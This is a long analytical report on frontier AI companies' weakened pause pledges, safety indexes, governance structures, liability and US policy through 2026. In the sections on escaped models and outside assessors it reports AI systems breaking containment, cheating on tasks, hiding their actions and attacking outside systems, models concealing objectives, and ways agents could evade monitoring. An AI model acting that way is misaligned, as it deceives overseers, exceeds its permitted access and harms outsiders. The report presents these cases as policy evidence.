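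These cases cannot show which condition matters most. Asilomar involved few laboratories, a shared funder and little money at stake, so nobody can tell whether it would have worked with only two of the three. The historical record may also make treaties look more successful than they are, because secret weapons programmes usually become known through defections or leaks, and some may never have been discovered.

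Mirror life may be another case. Biologists may one day be able to build bacteria from mirror images of natural molecules, and human immune systems might not recognise them. In December 2024, 38 scientists, including some who had hoped to build such organisms, warned against building them, which they thought was at least ten years away. As at Asilomar, few laboratories could attempt it and no company was selling a product that depended on it. The U.S. Government has now banned federal funding for creating mirror organisms, but privately funded laboratories are still free to try. The Chinese news site Huxiu (虎嗅网) reports that some scientists consider a ban premature.

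## What AI companies promised and did

Frontier AI companies began publishing safety promises in 2023, when the promises required little of them because no model was close to having the most dangerous abilities. In July of that year, seven American companies told the White House they would test their models for serious risks before release. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies from several countries agreed that each would choose and publish the level of risk it considered intolerable. They promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risk below that level. Both sets of promises were *voluntary commitments*, meaning that no law enforced them.

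### Promises to pause

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also wrote policies that tied safeguards to a model's dangerous abilities. Each made a promise that could have forced it to stop work, and later loosened that promise.

| Company | Original promise | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023: "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures fall behind | February 2026: delay development if Anthropic believes that it leads the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant |
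| OpenAI | December 2023: do not release a model whose risk is still "high" after safeguards, and stop developing one whose risk is still "critical" | April 2025: "we may adjust our requirements" if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024: "put on hold further deployment or development", or add other protections, if safeguards are not ready in time | February 2025: following the policy "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols" |

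Under its clause, OpenAI would lower its requirements only after confirming that the danger had changed, announcing the adjustment and checking that it did not meaningfully raise the overall risk. It would also keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. The reasoning behind the clause resembles Polborn's model, in which a player more careful than its rivals gives up strength for nothing. If criminals can already get a dangerous model from one company, a second company prevents less harm by withholding its own.

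That argument applies well to the misuse of released models. It is weaker for accidents in which a company loses control of its system, because every poorly controlled system adds another chance of disaster. Such clauses can also trigger one another. If three companies each tie their standards to their rivals', one company's lapse gives the second a reason to relax its standards, and the third can then cite both to justify relaxing its own.

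Anthropic replaced its automatic pause with one that depends on its leaders' judgement. It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, the "developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful companies would lose their ability to do safety research. It added that no company alone could provide some of the strongest safeguards, such as protecting a model from theft by a foreign government. The revised policy also adds duties, including regular public reports on risk, so it is not weaker in every respect.

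### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. The institute gathered public documents and test results up to 3 June and sent each company a survey. Seven outside experts then graded each company from A to F in each area, deciding for themselves how to weight the indicators. The institute averaged their grades.

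| Company | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | Safety policies | Plans for existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C | D |
| Meta | D | D+ | C− | F |
| Z.ai | D | D− | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | D− | F |
| xAI | D | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F | F |
| Mistral | not graded | F | F | F |

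Small differences between grades mean little. OpenAI scored 2.28, just under the 2.3 that would have kept it at a C+, and Anthropic's 2.66 was almost a B−. The institute keeps each expert's grades confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how much the seven disagreed.

The institute also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally. In 2025 Meta had promised to stop developing any model whose risk it judged critical and could not reduce. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the panel, said companies now plan to release systems even when doing so is demonstrably unsafe. His claim goes further than OpenAI's clause, which still requires stronger safeguards than the rival's.

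The index's scores are expert judgements, and the institute that publishes it campaigns on AI and organised the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the largest models. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that several panel members share the institute's concerns. Two of the 37 indicators reward companies for answering the institute's survey and for endorsing a statement on superintelligence that it organised in October 2025. The four companies that did not answer the survey have the four lowest scores. Their secrecy may have lowered their scores, or careless companies may be less willing to answer. Mistral objected that the method penalises companies that publish their models for customers to adapt, because those customers can add their own safeguards.

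The finding about pause pledges depends much less on the panel's opinions, because anyone can compare the old policies with the new ones.

### Why the promises weakened

The companies themselves mention their rivals, but a company that wants to drop an expensive promise has an obvious reason to blame competition.

The companies may also have changed their policies because they learned more about the risks. The first policies relied on guesses about abilities that no model yet had, and a company that never revised them would also deserve criticism. Some revisions do seem to reflect learning. Google DeepMind, for example, extended its policy to cover manipulation, models that pursue goals their developers did not intend, and the use of models inside the company. But better knowledge should make some promises stricter and others looser, and all four companies loosened their pause pledges. Better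 knowledge also does not explain why the safeguards a model needs should depend on a rival's behaviour. The risks had not turned out to be small, either. By mid-2026, Anthropic's Mythos model had found thousands of previously unknown security flaws in widely used software.

The promises may instead have been sincere but easy to make. A company that promises to pause at a distant threshold gives up nothing until it gets there. The managers who make the promise get credit for a sacrifice that later managers will have to make.

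A California law may also have contributed. Since January 2026, it has required large developers to publish a safety policy and follow it, so breaking a promise can now bring penalties. A cautious lawyer would advise removing any promise the company might not keep. Anthropic revised its policy in February 2026. If it did so because of the law, the old wording had overstated how firmly the company would keep its pledge.

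A company's attitude to regulation helps distinguish these explanations. A company that hesitates to pause mainly because of competition should support a rule that also binds its rivals, whereas one that no longer wants to pause should oppose it. Anthropic's chief executive has proposed laws that would slow the whole industry, although proposing a law is easier than complying with one. The Future of Life Institute, by contrast, advised both OpenAI and Google DeepMind to align their public policy positions with their stated safety commitments. Competition therefore seems a better explanation for Anthropic's revision than for the other two.

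### Models that escaped their tests

In summer 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta disclosed security incidents involving their AI systems. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Rep. Lieu's office, 2026) reports that a Meta model still in development hacked another organisation's system after a testing contractor accidentally gave it internet access.

In the most serious case, a group of OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke out of a contained environment to cheat on their assigned tasks, hid what they were doing and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was small.

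These incidents exposed a weakness in policies that focus on release, because an AI model can harm outsiders while its developer is still testing it. Polborn's race model assumes this can happen, but many others do not. The Future of Life Institute recommended that OpenAI assess the risks of internal use before a model spreads through the company, not afterwards.

Former employees have also accused OpenAI of disregarding warnings from its own staff. In July 2023 the company promised to give 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on how to control superintelligent AI. Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". *Fortune* reported the same month that the company had repeatedly refused the team's requests for computing power and had never delivered the promised share. OpenAI disbanded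 the team. Much of this account comes from people who left in a dispute, but the promise was public and specific, so the reported failure to keep it is harder to dismiss as a difference of opinion.

### Models that companies held back

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra, a model it was developing. It had reached this conclusion the night before, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI's policy then required it to slow development until it had suitable safeguards, and that it paused internal work that did not meet stricter security rules.

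Eleven days later, OpenAI went further and paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, after an unreleased model had reached outside systems during internal testing. It also tightened its controls and began rewriting its safety policy, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that the company also moved resources to safety.

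The August announcement is good evidence that a voluntary policy can affect a company's conduct. OpenAI had written the rule before it knew which model would trigger it, and following the rule delayed an important product. But OpenAI itself judged whether Astra had reached the threshold, and it would also decide when the safeguards were good enough.

In September the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported that the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was permitted to do. The company released a replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

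Anthropic kept Mythos from the general public as well, and in June released Fable 5, a successor with added safeguards. Holding back a model prevents the public from misusing it. It does less to prevent accidents inside the company, and the developer can still use the model to build the next one.

Companies may have had other reasons for these delays. A deceptive assistant that exceeds its instructions is a bad product, so OpenAI might have shelved GPT-6.1 Astra even if it cared only about its customers. The pause in training is harder to explain by concern for customers, because nobody outside the company was using the model.

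### The September statements

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools to slow AI down. The statement describes each company and country as under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow".

On 9 September, *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) reported a similar appeal from OpenAI. Three days later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay with a more detailed plan.

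In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that he had changed his mind about how fast to develop AI because AI had begun to accelerate its own development and the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a badly controlled group of agents might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over the whole internet. In 2023, he had thought a pause made little sense because models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He now argued that an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the risk.

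He proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of development, and governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to take only the first step without waiting for others. That step makes a slowdown easier to verify but does not itself slow development.

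*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk, who runs xAI's parent company, all endorsed the essay within nine hours of its publication. None of them had to give anything up to endorse it. David Sacks, a former Trump official, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, their appeal was either an attempt to capture the regulators or an election-season trick.

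According to Martin in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, the companies saw the situation as a kind of prisoner's dilemma. Their public statements cannot confirm this, because companies in a coordination game would make the same statements.

### What happened by December

Anthropic began working with embedded evaluators in October. On 30 November, Amodei (2026) set out principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and described further steps the company had taken alone. Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, by at least six weeks to improve the model's alignment and protect it from theft. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company would also wait 14 days after training each leading model before using it to improve later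 ones.

Amodei wrote that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company with a three-month lead would give up almost half of it by delaying six weeks. But six weeks is only about an eighth of a year, and Amodei had asked for a year or two.

It is also hard for outsiders to tell how much a company gives up by pausing pretraining. In the comments on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), one reader asked whether Anthropic might have just finished a round of pretraining and moved its computers to a later stage. Another replied that an insider would expose such a public deception. The embedded evaluators could check, but *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) reports doubts about how independent such groups are from the companies, since some share investors and funders with them.

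OpenAI called in September for shared standards and common rules on reporting incidents, but its *Building standards for the next phase of AI* lists an automated AI researcher, the kind of system most likely to speed up the race, among the company's main goals. On the day of Amodei's second essay, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed limits on how capable superintelligence should become relative to people. The limits would change over time, and companies would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before passing each new threshold. Downes (2026) called this a fancy way of saying there are no limits. The criticism seems fair until someone specifies the thresholds and who would enforce them.

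David Tan argued that a survivable accident would not bring rivals together, because the prize for winning would remain. These months were a small test of that argument. The Hugging Face attack did help bring the companies together, at least in what they said, and within three months one of them had given up some time. But the prize remained, and no company stopped competing for it. Anthropic had also sold shares to the public in November, and OpenAI had only postponed its own sale, so both had another reason to keep improving their models.

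### Whether a careful leader pulls others up

Amodei defends competing at the front by arguing that a careful company can start a "race to the top" by publishing safety techniques that others can use and by attracting staff and customers who then expect the same care from its rivals. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices persuaded them. He writes that a few such messages almost always make those companies much more interested in the practice.

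This is his own account. But Mowshowitz (2026) cautions in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may praise whatever the company is known for, giving its rivals a false idea of what matters to applicants.

Some practices spread from Anthropic to other companies. Anthropic published its policy on dangerous abilities in September 2023, OpenAI followed three months later, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024. Anthropic promised in September 2026 to admit embedded evaluators, and OpenAI announced agreements with four such groups in November. Governments were also asking for both practices, the first around the Seoul summit and the second in the White House Accord, so Anthropic's example may not be the only reason they spread.

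The index gives little sign that standards are rising. Of the eight companies graded in both winter 2025 and summer 2026, one improved, three stayed level and four fell. If the careful company strongly influenced the others, more of them should have improved, though the institute added two indicators between the editions, which may have affected the grades.

Competitors can also lead a careful company to weaken its commitments. Google DeepMind added its clause about other companies in February 2025, OpenAI added one that April, and Anthropic gave up its automatic pause in February 2026. Anthropic had the strongest reputation for care and was the last of the three to move, which looks more like a leader yielding to pressure than one raising others' standards.

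Most of the practices that spread do little to slow development. A company can publish a policy, run more tests and give evaluators access while developing as fast as before. A pause gives rivals time to catch up, and pledges to pause became weaker at every company where the index assessed them.

Mowshowitz also objects that a company racing to superintelligence encourages others to race. Amodei concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field", but thinks a leading company has more influence over the rest. Mowshowitz replies that a company can set an example from second place, as Amodei accepts.

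One commenter on StanislavKrym's post defends joining the AI race. Suppose a company believes there is an 80% chance that things will go well if it builds the most powerful AI first, and a 60% chance if a rival does. If the company has a one in three chance of finishing first, joining the race raises the probability of a good outcome from 60% to about 67%. But that gain disappears if joining also makes everyone hurry enough to lower the probability by seven percentage points. In Gan's model, a third competitor raises the chance of catastrophe by 22 points, from 53% to 75%, though the starting point is much more pessimistic. Every company that considers itself the most careful can use the commenter's argument to justify racing, though at most one of them can be right about being the most careful.

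Anthropic also held back the first version of its Claude model, which it trained in spring 2022 and kept for safety research. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic began selling Claude the following March. This supports the view that others would have raced without Anthropic, but gives little reason to expect rivals to copy a sacrifice. The six-week delay is a better test of the race to the top than any published policy, because a rival could match it only by giving up time of its own.

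## Owners, investors, staff and courts as checks on AI companies

Anthropic's own leaders chose its six-week delay. It is less clear who could have forced them to delay, or who could stop a future chief executive from releasing a dangerous model to meet a revenue target. Directors, trustees, investors, employees and courts all have some power over an AI company, but several of them would lose money by using that power.

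### Who appoints the directors and who can sue

Anthropic and OpenAI are both *public benefit corporations*, companies whose directors must by law weigh a stated public purpose against profit. Anthropic's purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale. Its directors must also consider the people its conduct materially affects.

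This duty mostly gives directors permission to put safety first. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), the law professor Stavros Gadinis says Twitter's directors could hardly have refused Elon Musk's very high offer, even if they thought him the wrong owner. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have turned it down. But both companies are registered in Delaware, where only shareholders can sue directors for neglecting the public purpose, and in a listed company they must own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million of stock, whichever is less. Judges also accept any informed and disinterested decision that a sensible person could approve, so such a lawsuit would rarely succeed.

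The two companies differ more in who controls the board.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints directors | A trust appoints four of the seven, and the founders control the vote on the other three | The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit, appoints all of them |
| Who normally decides whether a model is safe enough | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The chief executive or a designated alternative |
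| Who can overrule that decision | The board | The foundation's safety committee |
| Who can enforce the arrangement in court | The trustees, the company, the founders' holding company or very large investors | State attorneys general |

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has seats for five trustees with no financial stake in the company. According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), the prospectus denies them authority over strategy and daily management, so they cannot order a delay. They would have to persuade the directors they chose, or replace those directors with others willing to overrule the chief executive.

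Much therefore depends on who the trustees are. The founders helped select the first trustees. In an interview with Stokel-Walker (2026) for *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI*, the lawyer Kevin Frazier called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". In October 2026 the trustees were the head of a health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz thinks they look like a group chosen for good corporate governance, not for AI safety.

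The founders hold a single share that carries 50.1% of the general vote. It lapses after 90 days with fewer than three of the seven founders in their holding company, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Until then, as Mowshowitz interprets the filing, the founders can overrule the trust if the employees vote with them. The trust could probably restrain a chief executive who had lost the staff's support, but it would have much more trouble if the founders and staff all wanted to go ahead.

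One rule gives Anthropic's trustees a direct say. If the company wants to proceed with a model mainly because rivals' systems already make the world dangerous and its own adds little to that danger, both the board and the trust must explicitly approve its risk report (Sharma, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*). Several companies used the same argument about rivals when they loosened their promises to pause.

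Outside investors would find it very hard to enforce the trust agreement. Before suing, they must hold 10% of a class of voting power that excludes the founders' special share for a year, and they must keep that holding until the case ends. The Associated Press put Anthropic's value at about $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading. If the shares that count toward the threshold make up half of that value, a 10% holding would cost almost $90 billion.

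In October 2025, OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation controlled by the OpenAI Foundation, which can appoint and remove all of the corporation's directors. Under an agreement with California's attorney general, the foundation's safety committee can halt a release even if the model meets the company's safety thresholds. Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, though the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, does not.

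Unlike Anthropic's trustees, the foundation has a large financial interest in the company. Its 26% stake would be worth about $364 billion at the $1.4 trillion valuation OpenAI was reportedly seeking in September. A delay that cut the company's value by 5% would cost the foundation $18 billion that it could have given to charity. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

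### Five days in November 2023

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's non-profit board used its power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI but had no seat on the board. It offered jobs to Altman and any employees who followed him, and more than 700 of about 770 threatened to go. Altman returned within days, and most of the directors who had removed him left.

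OpenAI's employees had a financial reason to want Sam Altman back, as well as loyalty to him. The company had been arranging for them to sell shares at a price that valued it at $86 billion, and his dismissal put the sale in doubt.

The board also gave employees little reason to side with it. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a board member, voted to dismiss Altman and then signed the employees' letter demanding his return. He later testified, in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that he had sent other directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". The employees had not seen this memo when they decided whether to sign the letter.

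A law firm's review found that the directors had acted within their discretion, and that a breakdown in trust, not concern about safety, had prompted them. The episode is therefore strong evidence that the legal right to dismiss a popular chief executive gives directors little power if the staff can leave together for a company with plenty of computing power. It is weaker evidence that staff would revolt if directors delayed a release. Few employees would resign over another month of testing, and staff did not revolt when OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026, although management had not opposed that delay.

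Employees' threats to leave can also favour caution. More than a thousand employees of frontier companies signed the July 2026 statement on slowing AI down. If most of the staff wanted a delay, trustees who demanded one would be in a much better position than OpenAI's directors were.

### What the stock market punishes

In its November offering, Anthropic raised $81.3 billion from the public and another $26 billion privately, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). The buyers got almost no control, and according to the filing they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" put to a vote. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reports that the founders' extra votes were meant to help insulate them from outside shareholders.

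Such arrangements are common among technology companies, and investors do not seem to mind them much. Lichtenberg cites finance professor Jay Ritter's finding that technology companies with more than one class of shares beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in their first three years. This may be because stronger companies find it easier to insist on founder control. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might pay less for a public benefit corporation, but any such discount did not prevent the largest share offering on record.

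Founder control should weaken the kind of investor pressure that was associated with more injuries at firms close to their earnings forecasts, because disappointed investors cannot remove the board. But they can still sell their shares, and a lower share price makes it harder for the company to raise money and to pay staff in shares. It also reduces the wealth of the founders, who each own about 240 million shares, worth $20 billion at the offer price. A 10% fall would cost each of them about $2 billion on paper, or $400 million if they keep their promise to give away 80% of their stake.

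Anthropic looks able to afford a short delay. Its revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 45% in three months, and Mowshowitz calculates that it had $131 billion in cash before the offering. If a 90-day delay cost it a full quarter's growth at that rate, it would lose about $7.6 billion of revenue in that quarter, equal to about 6% of its cash. Revenue in later quarters would also be lower until it caught up.

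A pause of a year or two would be much harder, because Anthropic has already committed to spending so much on computing. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure. Mowshowitz puts all the company's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion, or about 12 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. A company with such commitments has to grow quickly to pay for them, whoever appoints its directors. Sharma recommends that boards work out the cost of a 90-day delay before they approve a launch. The same exercise would be useful before they commit to buying chips, since that also limits their later choices.

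Martin describes the market's reaction as a strong incentive against slowing down, and notes that AI shares fell in the week after the September calls for restraint. The fall fits his view, but share prices move for many reasons, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was listed yet. Anthropic's shares later provided a little evidence against his view. They fell below the offer price within a week of the listing, and Dario Amodei disclosed the six-week training delay on 30 November. By 4 December the shares were about 45% above the offer price, according to *Fortune*. Other news may explain the rise, but the announcement did not cause a collapse.

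OpenAI gave safety as its reason for staying private longer. Altman said in September that 2026 would be an "ill-advised moment" to go public, and that the company first had work to do on safety and alignment (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). He later said it would wait until it could "make confident safety decisions". At the same time, OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Private investors also want growth, though they do not reprice the company every day as the stock market would. Waiting also spared OpenAI from describing its recent security incidents in a prospectus.

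### What listed companies must disclose

Selling shares to the public brings duties that could make a company safer. Under American law, if a listed company misleads investors about something important, shareholders can sue and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can impose penalties. A listed company would therefore take a legal risk if it concealed a serious AI incident or exaggerated its safeguards.

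Anthropic's prospectus discloses that its models do a growing share of its coding and research, including safety research. According to Nolan, the prospectus also discloses that the models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, for example by concealing their objectives, and the company warns that its ability to measure how well they are aligned "may decline as a result". The section on risks is 69,800 words long, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026).

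But securities law protects investors, not the people a model might harm. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that Anthropic says little in the filing about risks to everyone else. The protection that risk warnings give against lawsuits could also help a careful company. Anthropic warns in the filing that it may delay or withhold models, so a shareholder who lost money on a delay could hardly claim to have been misled.

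The 737 MAX case suggests how large these penalties are. In 2022 Boeing paid $200 million to settle SEC charges that it had misled investors about the aircraft's safety. Shareholders had also sued its directors for failing to oversee safety, and the directors' insurers paid $237.5 million to settle. Together, these payments equal about 2% of the $20 billion that the grounding cost Boeing. The lawsuits may have made directors elsewhere more attentive, but they added little to the loss Boeing would have suffered anyway.

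### When the harm exceeds the value of the company

People injured by an AI system can sue its developer, but the developer cannot pay more than it is worth, as with Shavell's electric utility. If a company worth $1 trillion has a one in 1,000 chance of causing $50 trillion of harm, the expected harm is $50 billion, but the company can expect to lose at most $1 billion, or 2% of that. Holding the company liable even when it was not careless would help victims win in court but would not raise that limit.

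A company may be unable to pay the damages from a catastrophe. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, proposed a solution in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Courts would impose punitive damages after smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse, while the company could still pay.

Suppose the system with a one in 1,000 chance of causing the $50 trillion disaster also has a one in ten chance of causing a related accident that does $1 billion of harm. The company ignores $49 billion of the expected harm from the disaster. To make it count that sum, a court would have to charge $490 billion in extra damages after each small accident, since the chance of one is only one in ten. A measure that halved both risks would then save the company about $25 billion, the same as it saves society. Without the extra damages, it would save the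 company only about $550 million.

The award in this example is 490 times the harm the accident caused. In 1996 the US Supreme Court struck down punitive damages that were 500 times the compensation, and in 2003 it said that few awards of ten times or more would be lawful. A jury would also have to estimate the probability of a disaster that has never happened. If its estimate were ten times too high, the award would be $4.9 trillion and would bankrupt the company. And a company that faces a charge of $490 billion for a near miss has a strong reason to hide it.

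Weil also recommends compulsory insurance. An insurer charges for risk every year, before anything goes wrong, and can insist on inspections. The nuclear industry's own insurer, for example, uses inspection grades to set premiums. With a $500 billion policy, a company worth $1 trillion and its insurer could together pay 3% of the $50 trillion, up from 2% without insurance. For a developer worth $10 billion, the share would rise from 0.02% to about 1%, so compulsory insurance would do most to restrain small companies with dangerous systems.

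Insurers probably would not sell such a policy. Reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers, had only around $700 billion of capital worldwide in 2024, and most of it already backs policies against storms, earthquakes and other losses. Insurers also have no record of AI catastrophes on which to base a price. If they charged every developer the same premium, a careless company would save nothing by becoming more careful.

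### The nuclear precedent

Electricity companies and their suppliers in the United States were reluctant to build nuclear reactors because an accident could ruin them, and insurers would cover only a small part of the possible damage. In 1957, Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which capped the industry's liability and promised government money above what insurers would pay.

The industry now provides the money itself. The operator of a large US reactor must buy $500 million of insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all large reactors in the country contribute up to about $158 million per reactor, whoever was at fault. Together, the insurance and contributions provide about $16 billion. Congress would have to decide what to do about any further damage. Japan's government has estimated the cost of the Fukushima accident at close to $200 billion, so this money could cover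 about 8% of a similar disaster.

The shared payments give each owner a reason to care how well other companies run their reactors. An equivalent for AI might require five frontier companies to contribute up to $100 billion each. A company that could owe that much for a rival's accident would have more reason to report a reckless rival or share a safety technique. Even at its full $500 billion, the fund would cover only 1% of a $50 trillion disaster, but it could quickly compensate the victims of smaller ones.

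A cap on liability, by contrast, reduces the incentive to prevent the worst accidents, as critics of the Price-Anderson Act have long argued. Congress accepted the weaker incentive because it wanted a nuclear industry that private companies would not otherwise build. AI companies are already spending hundreds of billions of dollars without such protection, so a government has much less reason to offer it. It could require the shared payments without the cap.

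### The three researchers OpenAI dismissed

Courts and investors usually learn of a danger late, but employees may see it before a release. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found violations of its policies on sensitive information.

The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety, according to the Associated Press. Korbak said the company told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR, the outside evaluator, and that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. OpenAI replied that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

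Outsiders cannot settle this without knowing what the researchers shared and what their instructions were. A company must protect secrets, including details that would help someone steal or misuse a model. But even if OpenAI's account is entirely correct, the dismissals could make other employees more cautious about passing on worries, because they cannot easily tell what they are allowed to share. The dismissals also came ten days after the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

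The California law that makes developers publish safety policies also protects some employees who report dangers. Developers may not punish employees who work on serious risks if they report a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities or to managers who can act on it. The law does not list private evaluators such as METR among those recipients, so an employee who tells an evaluator about a danger may have less protection than one who tells the government, although the evaluator is more likely to understand the problem.

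Federal law also protects employees of listed companies who report suspected fraud against shareholders, and the SEC can pay a whistleblower 10–30% of the penalties it collects if they exceed $1 million. An engineer who knew that a company had lied to investors about a model's safeguards could use this law. It would be of little use if the company had described the danger accurately and deployed the model anyway.

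### Outside assessors with inside access

Evaluators used to test AI models mainly from outside the companies. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six staff from the evaluator METR access similar to that of its own employees, and compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

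In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay in publication. Readers cannot check whether a redaction is harmless, and a delay of a few weeks could matter if OpenAI releases the model in the meantime.

Assessors have already found problems that a company had missed or tolerated. Two researchers, from METR and Redwood Research, spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI used to monitor its internal AI agents. METR's report, published in October, describes several ways an agent could avoid monitoring, and notes that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when the tests began. OpenAI says it now monitors all such runs for its most capable models. The report appeared 13 days after the dismissals,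 so OpenAI was at least willing to let critical findings come out at an awkward time.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's assessors are in a weaker position than bank examiners. A bank cannot choose or dismiss its examiners, and the agency that employs them can order the bank to change its practices. Anthropic and OpenAI invited their assessors, who can report a danger but cannot delay a release. They depend on people with that power, such as Anthropic's directors or OpenAI's safety committee, to read the report and act on it.

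## What governments have done about AI

No American agency has a general power to order AI companies to change their practices, as bank regulators can with banks. In June 2026, however, the Commerce Department took two of Anthropic's models offline. Governments write the rules for AI, but they also buy it for their armies and offices. They want their own companies to stay ahead of foreign ones, so a rule that slows those companies down also sets back the government's own goals.

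### American policy and the lead over China

The White House declared in its AI Action Plan of July 2025 that "America is in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence". The plan has 103 recommendations, mainly for building data centres, removing rules and exporting American technology. By late August 2026, agencies had completed seven of them and partly carried out 54, according to the Wilson Center's *America’s AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026). The plan also called for stricter screening of orders for synthetic DNA, which someone could use to build a dangerous virus. The Wilson Center found no new government-wide enforcement of this screening, though some of the work may be secret.

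The administration also tried to stop states from regulating AI. In late 2025 President Trump signed an order that threatened the grant funding of states with "cumbersome" AI laws, according to Route Fifty's *House hearings highlight AI divides* (2026). In January 2026 the Justice Department set up a task force to challenge such laws in court.

Officials became more worried in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, its model that could find security flaws in widely used software. The treasury secretary and the chairman of the Federal Reserve called bank chiefs to an urgent meeting about it. By May, the White House was preparing to act as gatekeeper for the most powerful models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Hacking is the AI danger most likely to prompt action from a government focused on the short term, because an attack on banks or ministries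 would hurt the government immediately and voters would notice.

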